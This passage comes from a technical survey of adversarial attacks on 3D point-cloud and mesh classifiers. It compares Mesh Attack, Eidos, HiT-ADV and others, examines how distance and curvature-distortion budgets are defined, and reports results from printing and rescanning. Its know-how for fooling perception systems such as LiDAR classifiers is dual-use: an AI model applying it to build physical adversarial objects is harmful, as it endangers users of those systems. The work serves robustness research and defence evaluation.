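Without further constraints, single vertices move far out of place and triangles cut through one another, which makes the object unprintable. Zhang and colleagues therefore add three penalties. The first is the Chamfer distance between points sampled from the original and the altered mesh. The second, the Laplacian loss, sums the squared distance of each vertex from the average position of its neighbours. The third is called "edge length loss", although its formula contains no lengths. It sums $(\cos\theta + 1)^2$ over all edges, where θ is the angle between the two triangles that meet at the edge. The penalty is 0 if the triangles lie flat, 1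 at a right angle and 4 if one folds back onto the other. The Laplacian and angle penalties measure the roughness of the altered mesh alone, whereas curvature distortion compares it with the original.

Every vertex must also stay within 0.1 of its starting position. The following success rates are for attacks with random target classes and were measured on newly sampled points.

| Attack | Source of the new points | PointNet (%) | PointNet++ (%) | DGCNN (%) |
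|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN attack | mesh reconstructed from the altered cloud | 14.8 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Extended attack with normal projection | mesh reconstructed from the altered cloud | 19.7 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Mesh Attack | the altered mesh itself | 90.2 | 98.0 | 59.4 |

The comparison favours Mesh Attack, which skips reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues took the other figures from Wen and colleagues and ran their own attack on Manifold40, a version of ModelNet40 with closed surfaces. The advantage is still real for someone who makes objects, because they need a mesh for the printer anyway.

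Mesh Attack needs fairly large displacements. In tests on 250 shapes, it fooled PointNet in 85.4 per cent of cases with the cap at 0.1, 54.4 per cent at 0.06 and 5.5 per cent at 0.02. The point-moving attack of Xiang and colleagues succeeded every time with a perturbation that would shift each point by about 0.01 if spread evenly. This average is not directly comparable with a cap, because Xiang and colleagues let some points move much farther than others. Still, the gap suggests that much of PointNet's apparent fragility under small displacement norms comes from the attacker's freedom to move each point independently of its neighbours. Mesh Attack's success rate also fell on finer meshes, from 96.3 per cent with 2,000 triangles to 46.7 per cent with 32,000.

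Defences offer a separate way to check whether an attack has changed the surface. The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 under attack, so a high number means the defence worked.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Random removal of points (%) | Outlier removal (%) | IF-Defense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv (moved points) | 0.0 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| kNN attack | 8.5 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
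| Mesh Attack | 4.3 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 65.6 |

Removing points restores most of the accuracy against attacks on individual points but almost none against Mesh Attack, whose sampled points all lie on a continuous surface. *IF-Defense* (2020) treats changes to the surface and changes to the points separately. It recovers the surface with an implicit function, which describes a surface by assigning values to the space around it, and then optimises the positions of the points to make their distribution regular again. Of these defences, only IF-Defense helps much against Mesh Attack, but accuracy is still about 20 percentage points lower than for the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for those other attacks from *IF-Defense*.

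The altered meshes also fool MeshNet, which classifies meshes directly, without sampling points. Its accuracy fell from 91.9 per cent on the unaltered test shapes to 27.4 per cent on meshes that Zhang and colleagues had altered to fool PointNet, a drop that a peculiar choice of sample points can't explain.

### Resampling during the attack

An attacker who starts from a point cloud can also resample the surface during the optimisation. One of Liu and colleagues' shape attacks estimates the new surface after each gradient step, then spreads the 500 points to which the network is least sensitive evenly over it. When the defender removed outliers, this attack fooled PointNet in 81.6 per cent of cases, compared with 56.9 per cent for an ordinary gradient attack with the same limit and number of steps. But the 524 most influential points keep the positions the attack gave them, so the result doesn't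 show how well the attack would work if every point were resampled.

*Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that can make a digital attack succeed but stop working when the shape is made into a physical object: outliers, point movements that leave the shape unchanged, and rigid motions of the whole object. Its attack, HiT-ADV, deforms the point cloud around a few centres, so that neighbouring points move together. Before every iteration, it resamples the cloud and applies the rotation, shift and scaling that weaken the attack most. As a result, changes other than deformation do little to improve the attack.

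### Staying on the original surface

Some attacks keep the surface fixed and move only the points that sample it. *ε-Mesh Attack* (Cengiz, Gülşen et al., 2024) does this against networks that recognise facial expressions, where even a small deformation can alter the expression itself. It places one point at the centre of each triangle of a face mesh and keeps the point within that triangle. In each step, the attack discards the part of the gradient perpendicular to the triangle and moves the point within the triangle's plane. If the point crosses an edge, the attack brings it back, either to the nearest position in the triangle ("perpendicular" projection) or along the line to the centre ("central" projection). The parameter ε, between 0 and 1, shrinks the permitted triangle around its centre.

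With ε = 1 and perpendicular projection, accuracy fell almost to zero:

| Dataset | Test meshes | DGCNN, before and after (%) | PointNet, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA | 120 | 79.2 and 0.8 | 71.7 and 0.0 |
| Bosphorus | 84 | 69.0 and 0.0 | 60.7 and 7.1 |
| FaceWarehouse | 480 | 99.0 and 0.0 | 89.0 and 1.7 |

Central projection was weaker and left PointNet with 19.0 per cent accuracy on Bosphorus, whose meshes Cengiz and colleagues had to estimate from points.

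The budget in this attack limits only the sampling. The vertices don't move, so the mesh has exactly zero curvature distortion, however badly the network fails. The value of ε doesn't set a fixed distance, because the permitted movement depends on the size of the triangles. Splitting every triangle into four similar ones halves the movement that the same ε allows. Cengiz and colleagues report no resampling test, but their own sampling rule takes the centre of each triangle, so applying it again necessarily returns the original cloud.

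The point-to-surface attack of Tang and colleagues uses a softer version of the constraint. They train a network to estimate the direction from any position in space back to the surface, and use it to correct each step of the attack. On PointNet, the correction roughly halved both the L2 norm of the perturbation (from 0.72 to 0.37) and its Chamfer distance, and every attack still succeeded. Tang and colleagues don't test resampling either, and their attack would probably do badly in such a test because it pulls points back towards the original surface.

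### Printing and rescanning

A printed object is a stricter test, since the printer adds errors and the scanner determines where the points fall. Wen and colleagues printed 15 of their altered shapes and scanned them, and 11 still fooled PointNet. Zhang and colleagues did the same with 15 shapes from Mesh Attack, and 12 succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups picked their 15 shapes from attacks that had succeeded on newly sampled points, so these counts measure only the loss from printing and scanning. If the chosen shapes were typical, about 14 per cent of Wen and colleagues' attacks on PointNet would still succeed after resampling, printing and scanning, compared with about 72 per cent for Mesh Attack. Both estimates are rough because so few objects were tested.

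Lou and colleagues also report that rescanned prints fooled the classifier, as does *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025). An attack based on isometry, discussed below, was tested in a similar way. *Less Is More* (2025) instead prints only the altered region, as a patch that the attacker fixes to an unaltered printed object. The network classified the objects correctly without the patch and wrongly with it. This control rules out the printer and scanner as the sole cause of the errors.

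### Budgets for editors and for makers

Someone who can edit a point cloud after the scan can slide points along the surface as freely as they can deform it. Limiting only the distance to the original surface would leave this attacker almost unrestrained, as the results on faces show. The budget also has to limit how the points are arranged, using their displacements or a measure of density. *Topo-ADV* (2026), for example, reports a uniformity score, which is low when an attack preserves the local spacing of the points. An attacker who interferes with a LiDAR sensor has less freedom but can still affect which parts of the surface the cloud covers.

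An attacker who makes a physical object, or submits a mesh that the operator will sample, cannot choose the points. A displacement norm on the points is the wrong budget for this attacker because it counts movement along the surface, which does not change the shape. The budget should limit how far the surface moves or how much its curvature changes, and the success rate should be measured on newly sampled points. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend shape attacks for real objects and distributional attacks for digital data.

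*Navigating Threats* describes an attack on LiDAR that simulates the scanner by calculating where its rays meet the triangles of a mesh, then shapes the mesh so that the resulting points mislead the model. The attack had no strict L2 or Chamfer limit because resemblance to the original object was not a priority. In practice, the object had to stand up and fit into a printer, which limited its size to 45 by 45 by 41 centimetres.

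## Distance budgets: displacement norms, Chamfer and Hausdorff

Researchers use the same few distances as hard limits, penalties and scores. An attack enforces a hard limit at every step. The untargeted attack of Mariani and colleagues, for example, pulls back any vertex that moves too far from its starting position. A penalty is a term in the attacker's objective that discourages large changes without ruling them out, and their targeted attack uses one. Researchers calculate a score after the attack has finished, and it may have had no influence on the attack. Mariani and colleagues score both attacks by the average distance between matching vertices and by curvature distortion.

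Many attacks mix these roles. CFG, the transfer attack from *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, enforces an L-infinity limit and adds a Chamfer penalty, because the limit alone doesn't guarantee that the change is imperceptible. In their point-moving attack, Xiang and colleagues penalise the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, search for a good penalty weight in ten steps, and keep the smallest change that succeeded. Wen and colleagues confuse the roles when they describe this attack as a limit on how far each point moves.

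### Why success rates and distances don't give a ranking

Suppose the smallest changes that make a network misclassify three shapes are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. An ideal penalty attack finds these changes, so it always succeeds, with an average distance of 0.5. An ideal attack with a hard limit of 0.5 that always uses the full limit has the same average but fails on the third shape. Raising the limit to 1 makes it succeed on all three, but its average doubles to 1, which makes it look twice as conspicuous as the penalty attack. If the penalty attack fails on the third shape and the average covers only successes, its average drops to 0.3 and the attack seems subtler because of the failure.

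Attacks that use different kinds of distance limit are no easier to compare. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing networks that process LiDAR scans, attacks a network that labels every point in a street scene. The network's overlap with the correct labels falls from 64.7 per cent to 41.7 per cent under the largest L2 limit tested, and to 34.7 per cent under the largest L-infinity limit tested. Because the two limits aren't matched, these figures don't show that L-infinity attacks are more dangerous.

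A fairer comparison shows the success rate at every distance. In *Eidos*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) plot the share of shapes on which an attack succeeds with a change smaller than D, for increasing D. They tested their own attack, also called Eidos, and SI-Adv on a PointNet protected by DUP-Net, a defence that removes outliers and then fills in new points. SI-Adv had the higher overall success rate, 90.8 per cent against 76.6 per cent, but Eidos succeeded more often when only small Hausdorff distances counted. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a study of images, compares averages only over inputs on which both attacks succeeded.

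### The formulas

Let X be the original cloud of n points and Y the altered cloud of m points. If the points correspond one to one, then m = n and $\delta_i = y_i - x_i$ is the displacement of point i, with coordinates $\delta_{i,c}$.

| Measure | Formula | Needs correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Per-point L2 | $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2$, usually limited for every i | yes |
| Total L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2^2}$ | yes |
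| L-infinity | $\max_{i,c} \lvert \delta_{i,c} \rvert$ | yes |
| Chamfer | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y \in Y} \min_{x \in X} \lVert y-x \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X} \min_{y \in Y} \lVert x-y \rVert_2^2$ | no |
| One-sided Hausdorff | $\max_{y \in Y} \min_{x \in X} \lVert y-x \rVert_2^2$ | no |

An L-infinity limit of 0.1 lets a point move up to 0.17, because each of its three coordinates can change by 0.1. Tsai and colleagues call their limit L-infinity, but they shorten any displacement longer than 0.1 to that length, which makes it a per-point L2 limit.

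Chamfer and Hausdorff distances match each point with the nearest point in the other cloud, so they also work when the attacker adds or deletes points. Papers define these distances differently. Wen and colleagues use the formulas above, while Tsai and colleagues keep only the first half of the Chamfer formula, which measures from the altered cloud to the original. *Topo-ADV* uses both halves but doesn't square the distances.

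### One outlier or 1,024 small moves

Suppose 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, about 0.12 apart. One attack moves the top point outwards by 0.5 and leaves the others in place. Another moves every point outwards by 0.0156, which is 0.5 divided by the square root of 1,024.

| Measure | One point moves 0.5 | Every point moves 0.0156 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest per-point L2 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
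| Total L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| Hausdorff, one-sided and squared | 0.25 | 0.00024 |
| Chamfer, altered to original only, squared | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| Chamfer, both directions, squared | 0.00026 | 0.00049 |
| Chamfer, both directions, not squared | 0.0006 | 0.031 |

These values hold if each moved point is still closest to the original point it came from, which is true here because the points move straight outwards. If the top point slid 0.5 along the surface instead, it would end up within about 0.07 of another original point, and the squared Hausdorff distance would be below 0.005.

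The total L2 norm is the same for a spike half as long as the radius and for a slightly larger sphere. The squared two-way Chamfer distance is even smaller for the spike than for the larger sphere. In one direction, the spike adds 0.25 to a sum that the formula divides by 1,024. In the other, it adds almost nothing, because the top point's original position still has neighbours only 0.12 away. Without squaring, the gap widens to a factor of about fifty.

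Attack results show the same weakness. When Xiang and colleagues added points under a Chamfer penalty, the most distant one ended up 0.42 from the object, compared with 0.18 under a Hausdorff penalty. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) uses an unsquared, one-directional Chamfer distance as a penalty and also caps it at 30 centimetres. The few points that moved went far. On an object with 100 points, this cap would allow a single point to move almost 30 metres.

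The Hausdorff distance has the opposite fault. Once one point is 0.1 away from the original, all the others can move out to the same distance without increasing it. The one-sided version also does not detect holes. If an attacker moves all 1,024 points to the position of one original point, the distance is zero because every altered point coincides with an original one. The half of the Chamfer formula that starts from the original points detects this. *LiDAR-SHIELD* uses the symmetric version as its score, which rises as its attacks delete more points.

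Wen and colleagues penalise both distances, with weights of 0.1 for Hausdorff and 1 for Chamfer. For the spike, the weighted Hausdorff term is 0.025, about a hundred times the Chamfer term. For the enlarged sphere, it is a twentieth of the Chamfer term. So the Hausdorff term acts mainly on outliers, even with its small weight.

Real perturbations usually fall between these two extremes. In Xiang and colleagues' point-moving attack, about 80 per cent of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the rest moved no more than 0.03. The average total norm was 0.30, so the small moves account for less than a quarter of the squared norm, and the remaining fifth of the points account for the rest. Reporting the largest displacement, or the whole distribution, alongside the total would show this unevenness.

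### Limits measured in edge lengths

For their untargeted attack on meshes, Mariani and colleagues set the limit ε to 3ρ, where ρ is the median edge length, and the step length to 0.3ρ. They prefer a hard limit when they want close control over the deformation, since a penalty weight controls it only indirectly. Their examples become visibly more distorted as the limit increases from one to two to three edge lengths.

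But ρ depends on the mesh as well as the object. Dividing every triangle into four similar ones leaves the surface unchanged and halves every edge, so it also halves ε. For a surface of area 1 made of nearly equilateral triangles, simple geometry gives these values:

| Vertices | Edge length ρ | Limit of 3ρ | Limit as a share of the radius of a ball with area 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.048 | 0.144 | 51% |
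| 7,000 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 14% |

On the coarse mesh, the attacker may move every vertex by half the radius of the ball. Mariani and colleagues show an attack whose deformation stays consistent as they reduce a mesh from 7,000 vertices to 500, but it is targeted and has no ε, so it doesn't test the edge-length rule.

The rule also makes their results hard to compare across datasets. Under the same nominal limit, the average displacement in their untargeted attack was 0.0086 on CoMA, 0.039 on FAUST and 0.077 on SMAL. Different edge lengths may explain part of this ninefold difference.

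Edge length is a sensible unit for limiting jitter. If a vertex rises by h while its neighbours, a distance ρ away, stay still, the edges between them tilt by an angle whose tangent is h/ρ. A limit of three edge lengths caps this tilt at about 72 degrees on any mesh, whereas a fixed limit of 0.05 allows steeper spikes as the mesh gets finer. When neighbouring vertices move together, the tilt no longer depends on ρ in this way, but halving the edge length still halves how far an arm may bend. A limit proportional to the size of the object would be easier to justify for the smooth deformations that Mariani and colleagues aim for.

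The total L2 norm also depends on resolution, but in the opposite direction. Sampling the same deformation with 4,096 points instead of 1,024 doubles the norm. Mariani and colleagues avoid this by defining the norm with each vertex weighted by the surface area around it. On a surface of area 1, the weighted norm is the root-mean-square displacement, which hardly changes when the mesh is refined.

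### Penalising gaps between neighbours

Tsai and colleagues tackle outliers with a penalty on the spacing of the altered cloud. For each point p, they average the squared distances to its k nearest neighbours, N(p):

$$d_p = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \lVert p-q \rVert_2^2, \qquad D_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p w_p\, d_p .$$

The weight $w_p$ is 1 if $d_p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the penalty acts only on points that are far from their neighbours. In the sphere example with k = 6, moving the top point outward by 0.5 raises its $d_p$ from about 0.014 to about 0.27. Enlarging the whole sphere changes the spacing by less than 2 per cent.

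Tsai and colleagues set the threshold at 1.1 times the standard deviation of all the $d_p$. Taken literally, this would penalise nearly every point of an evenly spaced cloud, where the standard deviation is close to zero. *Eidos* gives a version of the formula that adds the mean, so that only points with unusually wide gaps exceed the threshold.

The full attack also includes a one-sided Chamfer penalty and the per-point limit of 0.1. The attack blocks moves into the object's interior, because a scanner couldn't see those points and they would make it harder to reconstruct a surface. The limit seems to matter for some shapes. With random target classes, the attack fooled PointNet++ in 95.3 per cent of trials on airplanes but only 16.3 per cent on bottles, and Tsai and colleagues suggest the budget was too small for bottles.

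*A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) agrees that the spacing penalty greatly reduces outliers. The penalty should therefore also help attacks survive outlier removal, a defence that deletes points whose average distance to their neighbours is unusually large. Across 30 settings of this defence on PointNet++, Tsai and colleagues' untargeted attack succeeded in 98 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, and their attack with random targets in 43 to 69 per cent. In the comparison of defences above, though, outlier removal restored PointNet's accuracy to 76.6 per cent against the same method. The tests used different networks, and Tsai and colleagues took their points from a reconstructed surface, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that an attack survives the defence.

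The penalty does not guarantee a natural-looking surface either. Wen and colleagues find the resulting shapes rugged, while Mariani and colleagues say that the penalty often smooths too much and blurs sharp edges. Both could be right, since Mariani and colleagues add that it needs careful tuning. The penalty also ignores the original shape. When k is 6, seven points that drift away together escape the penalty, because each still has six close neighbours.

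### Minimising several distances at once

An attack that sums several penalties has to balance them against misclassification. Eidos separates the two goals by adapting boundary projection, a method for images.

While the network still gives the correct label, Eidos moves the points in the direction that most reduces the score for that label relative to the others. Once the network errs, the attack turns to reducing the distance. It calculates the direction d that would increase the distance fastest, and removes the part of d that would also affect the classification:

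$$v = d - \langle d, g \rangle\, g ,$$

where g is the gradient of the classification loss, scaled to length 1. If g = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then v = (0, 0.8). A small step against v reduces the distance and, to a first approximation, leaves the classification loss unchanged. If the network returns to the correct label anyway, Eidos goes back to the first phase. It keeps the adversarial cloud with the smallest distance found so far.

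When there are several measures, Eidos uses the Gram-Schmidt process to make their directions perpendicular to g and to one another, then takes a step for each. The process removes from each direction whatever it shares with earlier ones, so the order of the measures can affect the result.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on PointNet with 1,000 ModelNet40 shapes. Every version in the following table had a success rate of 100 per cent. The Chamfer distance is one-sided, and both the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are squared.

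| What Eidos minimises | Total L2 | Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total L2 | 0.071 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Chamfer | 0.507 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Hausdorff | 0.576 | 1.58 | 0.26 |
| Change in local curvature | 0.726 | 3.47 | 5.07 |
| All four | 0.337 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Each distance is smallest when the attack minimises it directly, but this makes the other distances larger. Minimising the Chamfer distance gives an L2 norm seven times as large as minimising L2 does, probably because points can move towards their neighbours' old positions without increasing the Chamfer distance much. The combined version is a compromise and does not have the lowest value in any of these columns.

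A few shapes also distort the averages. In the L2-minimising version, the mean Chamfer distance implies a root-mean-square L2 norm of at least 0.25, but the mean norm is only 0.071. This is possible only if some shapes changed far more than the rest, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues mention exceptions with norms around 2. A median would better describe the change to a typical shape.

They also compared the combined version with three earlier attacks on PointNet. One of these, GSDA, perturbs the cloud's frequencies on a graph that links neighbouring points.

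| Attack | How it restrains the change | Success (%) | Total L2 | Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | penalties on Chamfer, Hausdorff and curvature | 97 | 4.49 | 4.81 | 0.73 | 125 |
| GSDA | penalties on Chamfer and Hausdorff | 97 | 5.45 | 4.70 | 2.65 | 139 |
| SI-Adv | L-infinity limit of 0.16 | 100 | 0.65 | 3.08 | 4.25 | 0.08 |
| Eidos, all four measures | minimises them after the network errs | 100 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 2.5 |

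Eidos has the lowest value on all three distances, but it is the only attack designed to minimise all three. The ranking of the other attacks depends on the distance used. SI-Adv has a much smaller L2 norm than Wen and colleagues' attack, but its squared Hausdorff distance is nearly six times as large.

The L2 figures for the two penalty attacks are suspicious. Against DGCNN, Wen and colleagues' attack has an average L2 norm of 19.5, which would mean a root-mean-square displacement of 0.61 per point on an object of radius 1. Yet its Hausdorff value implies that even the farthest altered point typically lies only about 0.07 from the original cloud. Small gradient steps are unlikely to move points that far while leaving the cloud almost unchanged. Reordering the rows before measurement would explain both numbers, because it breaks the correspondence that the L2 norm requires but does not affect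 the Hausdorff distance.

Later papers still combine several distances and use them in different roles. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) reports Chamfer, Hausdorff and L2 distances with success rate and running time. *Topo-ADV* states a per-point L2 limit and penalises the Chamfer distance and changes in surface normals and curvature. It also penalises the difference between each point's displacement and the average displacement of its neighbours. Unlike the spacing penalty, this penalty uses the original cloud, and it is zero when a whole region moves by the same amount.

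Definitions of the Hausdorff distance still vary. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which attacks models that describe point clouds in words, defines it without squaring, so a value of 0.1 there corresponds to 0.01 in the papers that square it.

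## Curvature distortion: definition, computation and what it misses

In the sphere example above, a spike and a slight enlargement had the same total L2 norm, although only the spike gives the surface a sharp point. Curvature distortion measures the change in bending instead of the movement. Mariani and colleagues define it as the average absolute difference in mean curvature between matching vertices of the original and the altered shape. If the mesh has n vertices, with mean curvature $H_i$ before the attack and $H_i'$ after it, the score is

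$$C(X, X') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert H_i' - H_i \rvert .$$

When a sphere of radius 1 grows to a radius of 1.02, its mean curvature drops from 1 to 0.98 at every vertex, and the score is 0.02. Mariani and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how noticeable an attack is.

### How other papers adopted the score

Wen and colleagues had already penalised changes in curvature on point clouds, and Mariani and colleagues credit them with partly solving the problem of jagged surfaces. *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes* (Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues, 2021) reused the definition for attacks that apply one spectral change to many shapes. Rampini and colleagues argue that the average distance between matching vertices is probably a poor guide to how noticeable an attack is. A smooth deformation has to move more of the shape to fool the classifier, so it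 does worse on distance, but they believe local distortions usually disturb viewers more. They did not test this on viewers.

In *SAGA*, Stolik, Lang and Avidan (2022) attack autoencoders and use the score to compare the altered mesh with the original, which shows how much the attack distorted its input, and the autoencoder's output with the attacker's target shape, which shows how well the attack worked. They rejected average distance because it ignores how the vertices are connected. If two neighbouring vertices swap places, each moves only a short way, but the triangles around them fold over. A smooth change of pose, by contrast, moves many vertices far but can still look natural.

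Stolik and colleagues call the score typical of attacks on mesh classifiers, but the two papers they cite for this share two authors, Cosmo and Rodolà. The definition also varies. *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks*, a student project by Ben-Shlomo and Men (2021), describes the score as an "L2 difference" in a table caption and as an averaged absolute difference in the text. For a difference of 3 at each of 7,000 vertices, the average is 3 but the L2 norm is 251. Ben-Shlomo and Men's best results are close to 4, and they compare them with a value of 3.05 from Mariani and colleagues, so they probably computed an average.

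### Computing the score on a mesh

None of these papers names the method it used to estimate mean curvature. The obvious candidate is the cotangent Laplacian, which the attacks of all three research groups already use. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ij}$ be the two angles opposite the edge between vertices i and j, and let $a_i$ be a third of the total area of the triangles around vertex i. The mean-curvature vector at vertex i is then

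$$\mathbf{H}_i = \frac{1}{4a_i}\sum_{j} (\cot\alpha_{ij} + \cot\beta_{ij})\,(x_i - x_j),$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. It is half the Laplacian of the vertex coordinates. On a smooth, finely meshed surface it points along the normal, and its length is approximately the absolute value of the mean curvature.

Suppose that a vertex sits in a flat patch of equilateral triangles with edges of length 0.1, and an attacker raises it by 0.01. All the angles stay close to 60 degrees, with a cotangent of 0.577, and $a_i$ is 0.00866. The horizontal parts of the six edge vectors cancel, which leaves

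$$H_i \approx \frac{6 \times 1.155 \times 0.01}{4 \times 0.00866} = 2 .$$

The surface now bends at this vertex as much as a ball of radius 0.5 does. Each of the six neighbours gets a mean curvature of about −0.33, because the surface curves upwards there. The absolute changes add up to 4, so on a mesh of 1,000 vertices the score is 0.004. More generally, raising one vertex by a small height h, on a patch with edge length ρ, changes its mean curvature by $2h/\rho^2$.

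The Laplacian formula in Mariani and colleagues' paper is missing a minus sign on the diagonal entries, and Ben-Shlomo and Men repeat the formula without it. With the sign restored, each row of the matrix sums to zero, so translating the whole mesh does not change the result.

An estimate of mean curvature can be signed or unsigned. The unsigned version is the length of the mean curvature vector, so it cannot distinguish a bump from a dent. If someone pushes in part of a ping-pong ball so that the dent mirrors the original cap, the unsigned curvature changes only around the rim. The signed version is the inner product of the vector with the outward normal, and it changes from 1/r to −1/r at each point in the dent, where r is the ball's radius. But it misses triangles that fold over within a flat region. Their edges all lie in the plane, so the vector does too, and its inner product with the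 normal is zero. The unsigned version would usually detect the fold.

The average can count every vertex equally or weight each one by the area around it. "Average" suggests equal weights, and Stolik and colleagues refer to an average over vertices, but designers often give detailed regions more vertices, so equal weights make those regions count for more than their area. Suppose a hand covers 5 per cent of a body's area but has 30 per cent of its vertices, and an attack changes the mean curvature by 10 throughout the hand and nowhere else. The score is 3 with equal weights and 0.5 with area weights. Mariani and colleagues weight vertices by area when they define the norm of a displacement, but do not mention weights for curvature. The areas can be taken from the original mesh or the altered one. The original is preferable because the attacker can't influence its areas.

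On an open mesh, such as a face that ends at the neck, the formula can give a nonzero value at the border even where the surface is flat. At a vertex on a straight border of a flat sheet, it gives a vector of length about 1.15/ρ. This vector lies in the sheet, so the signed version is unaffected. In the unsigned version, stretching the border's edges by a few per cent can produce a large difference, so it is safer to leave border vertices out.

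### Why rough changes cost more

Suppose that every point moves a small distance h along the outward normal, where h may vary across the surface. To first order, the mean curvature changes by

$$\delta H = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla^2 h + (\kappa_1^2 + \kappa_2^2)\,h\right).$$

Here H is half the divergence of the outward normal, so it is positive on a sphere, and $\nabla^2$ is the Laplacian with its ordinary sign, equal to −Δ in the notation used above for vibration patterns. The term with the principal curvatures gives the effect of moving an already curved surface outwards, so a growing sphere becomes flatter. The Laplacian term gives the effect of uneven movement. At the top of a bump, $\nabla^2 h$ is negative, so this term raises the mean curvature.

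If h is one of the surface's vibration patterns, with eigenvalue λ, then $\nabla^2 h = -\lambda h$ and the formula becomes

$$\delta H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda - \kappa_1^2 - \kappa_2^2\right) h .$$

On a sphere of radius 1, both principal curvatures are 1. The patterns are the spherical harmonics, which have eigenvalue ℓ(ℓ + 1) at degree ℓ. The table shows how much each pattern adds to the score when the average size of h is 0.01.

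| Degree | Effect on the sphere | Eigenvalue | Change in H, divided by h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows evenly | 0 | −1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | shifts to one side | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | becomes slightly elongated or flattened | 6 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | ripples | 110 | 54 | 0.54 |

The ripple's score is 27 times the elongation's, although their normal displacements have the same average size. For rough patterns, λ is much larger than the curvature terms, and the score grows in proportion to the squared frequency.

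This also shows that a band-limited attack gets a low score largely because of the band limit itself. By Weyl's law, the k-th eigenvalue on a surface of area 1 is roughly 4πk. Mariani and colleagues use the 40 smoothest patterns, so the eigenvalue λ reaches about 500, and a displacement of 0.001 in the roughest permitted pattern changes the mean curvature H by at most about 0.25. On a mesh of 7,000 vertices, raising a single vertex by the same 0.001 changes H at that vertex by 12.

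The formula also helps explain an inconsistency in Mariani and colleagues' paper. The colour scale for curvature distortion in the opening figure ends at 0.05, but the average in the table for targeted attacks on FAUST is 3.05. With an average displacement of about 0.06, a score of 3 corresponds to an eigenvalue near 100, meaning a smooth pattern well inside the band limit. The value in the table is therefore about the right size for shapes of area 1, and the figure probably uses a different scaling.

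If the points also move along the surface by a small vector T, rather than only along the normal, the change in mean curvature includes an extra term $T \cdot \nabla H$, because each vertex keeps its index but moves to a place where the curvature may be different. For example, a capsule made of a cylinder of radius 0.1 with a hemisphere at each end has mean curvature 5 on the cylinder and 10 on the hemispheres. If a vertex slides across the seam, its mean curvature changes by 5, although the capsule keeps its shape. Matching vertices by index can therefore raise the distortion score even when the surface doesn't visibly change.

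### Units and the size of the shape

Mean curvature has units of inverse length. Shrinking a sphere of radius 1 to an area of 1 therefore multiplies the curvature distortion score of an otherwise identical deformation by about 3.5, while the displacements get smaller. An attack can appear to distort curvature less than another and move vertices farther only because its shapes are larger.

Rampini and colleagues say they use the same animal shapes and experimental setup as Mariani and colleagues, and they list both sets of scores in one table. But according to the caption of their opening figure, the animals have different scales, and it is unclear whether they removed these differences before measuring curvature. Stolik and colleagues do not report normalising their shapes. Their average curvature distortion on faces is 12.7, compared with 3.3 for Mariani and colleagues' targeted attack,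 but without knowing the scale of the shapes, one can't tell how much of this gap comes from the attacks.

Multiplying the score by the square root of the original shape's surface area removes the units. A score of 0.5 on a sphere of radius 1 becomes 1.8, the same as the score for that deformation on a sphere of area 1. Authors could report this number without rescaling their data. Scores for a spider and a ball would still not be comparable, because thin legs have a high mean curvature whatever the overall size.

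### Mesh resolution and noise

A smooth deformation has nearly the same score on a coarse and a fine mesh, provided that both meshes represent it well. Noise behaves differently. Suppose that every vertex of a nearly flat, regular mesh moves along the normal by a random amount, independently of its neighbours, with a standard deviation σ. From the formula for the mean-curvature vector, the average absolute change in H is about $1.7\,\sigma/\rho^2$. For σ = 0.0001 and a surface of area 1, this gives the following scores:

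| Vertices | Edge length ρ | Score from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.048 | 0.07 |
| 7,000 | 0.013 | 1.0 |
| 28,000 | 0.006 | 4.2 |

On an adult's body, noise of this size would be about an eighth of a millimetre. At 28,000 vertices it would score higher than the 3.05 that Mariani and colleagues report for their deliberate deformations on FAUST. The extra sensitivity is useful if jitter looks worse on a fine mesh, where it tilts the triangles more steeply. But it also means that a small measurement error, such as one from printing and rescanning a shape, can overwhelm the change the attacker intended.

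Rampini and colleagues tried their attack on meshes with 30 to 50 per cent of the original number of vertices. The average score fell to 0.80, from 1.31 at full resolution on the same kind of classifier. They computed new perturbations for the coarser meshes, and suggest that PointNet is easier to fool when it receives fewer points. The test therefore doesn't show how the score of a fixed deformation depends on resolution. That would require applying the same smooth displacement to meshes of one shape at several resolutions.

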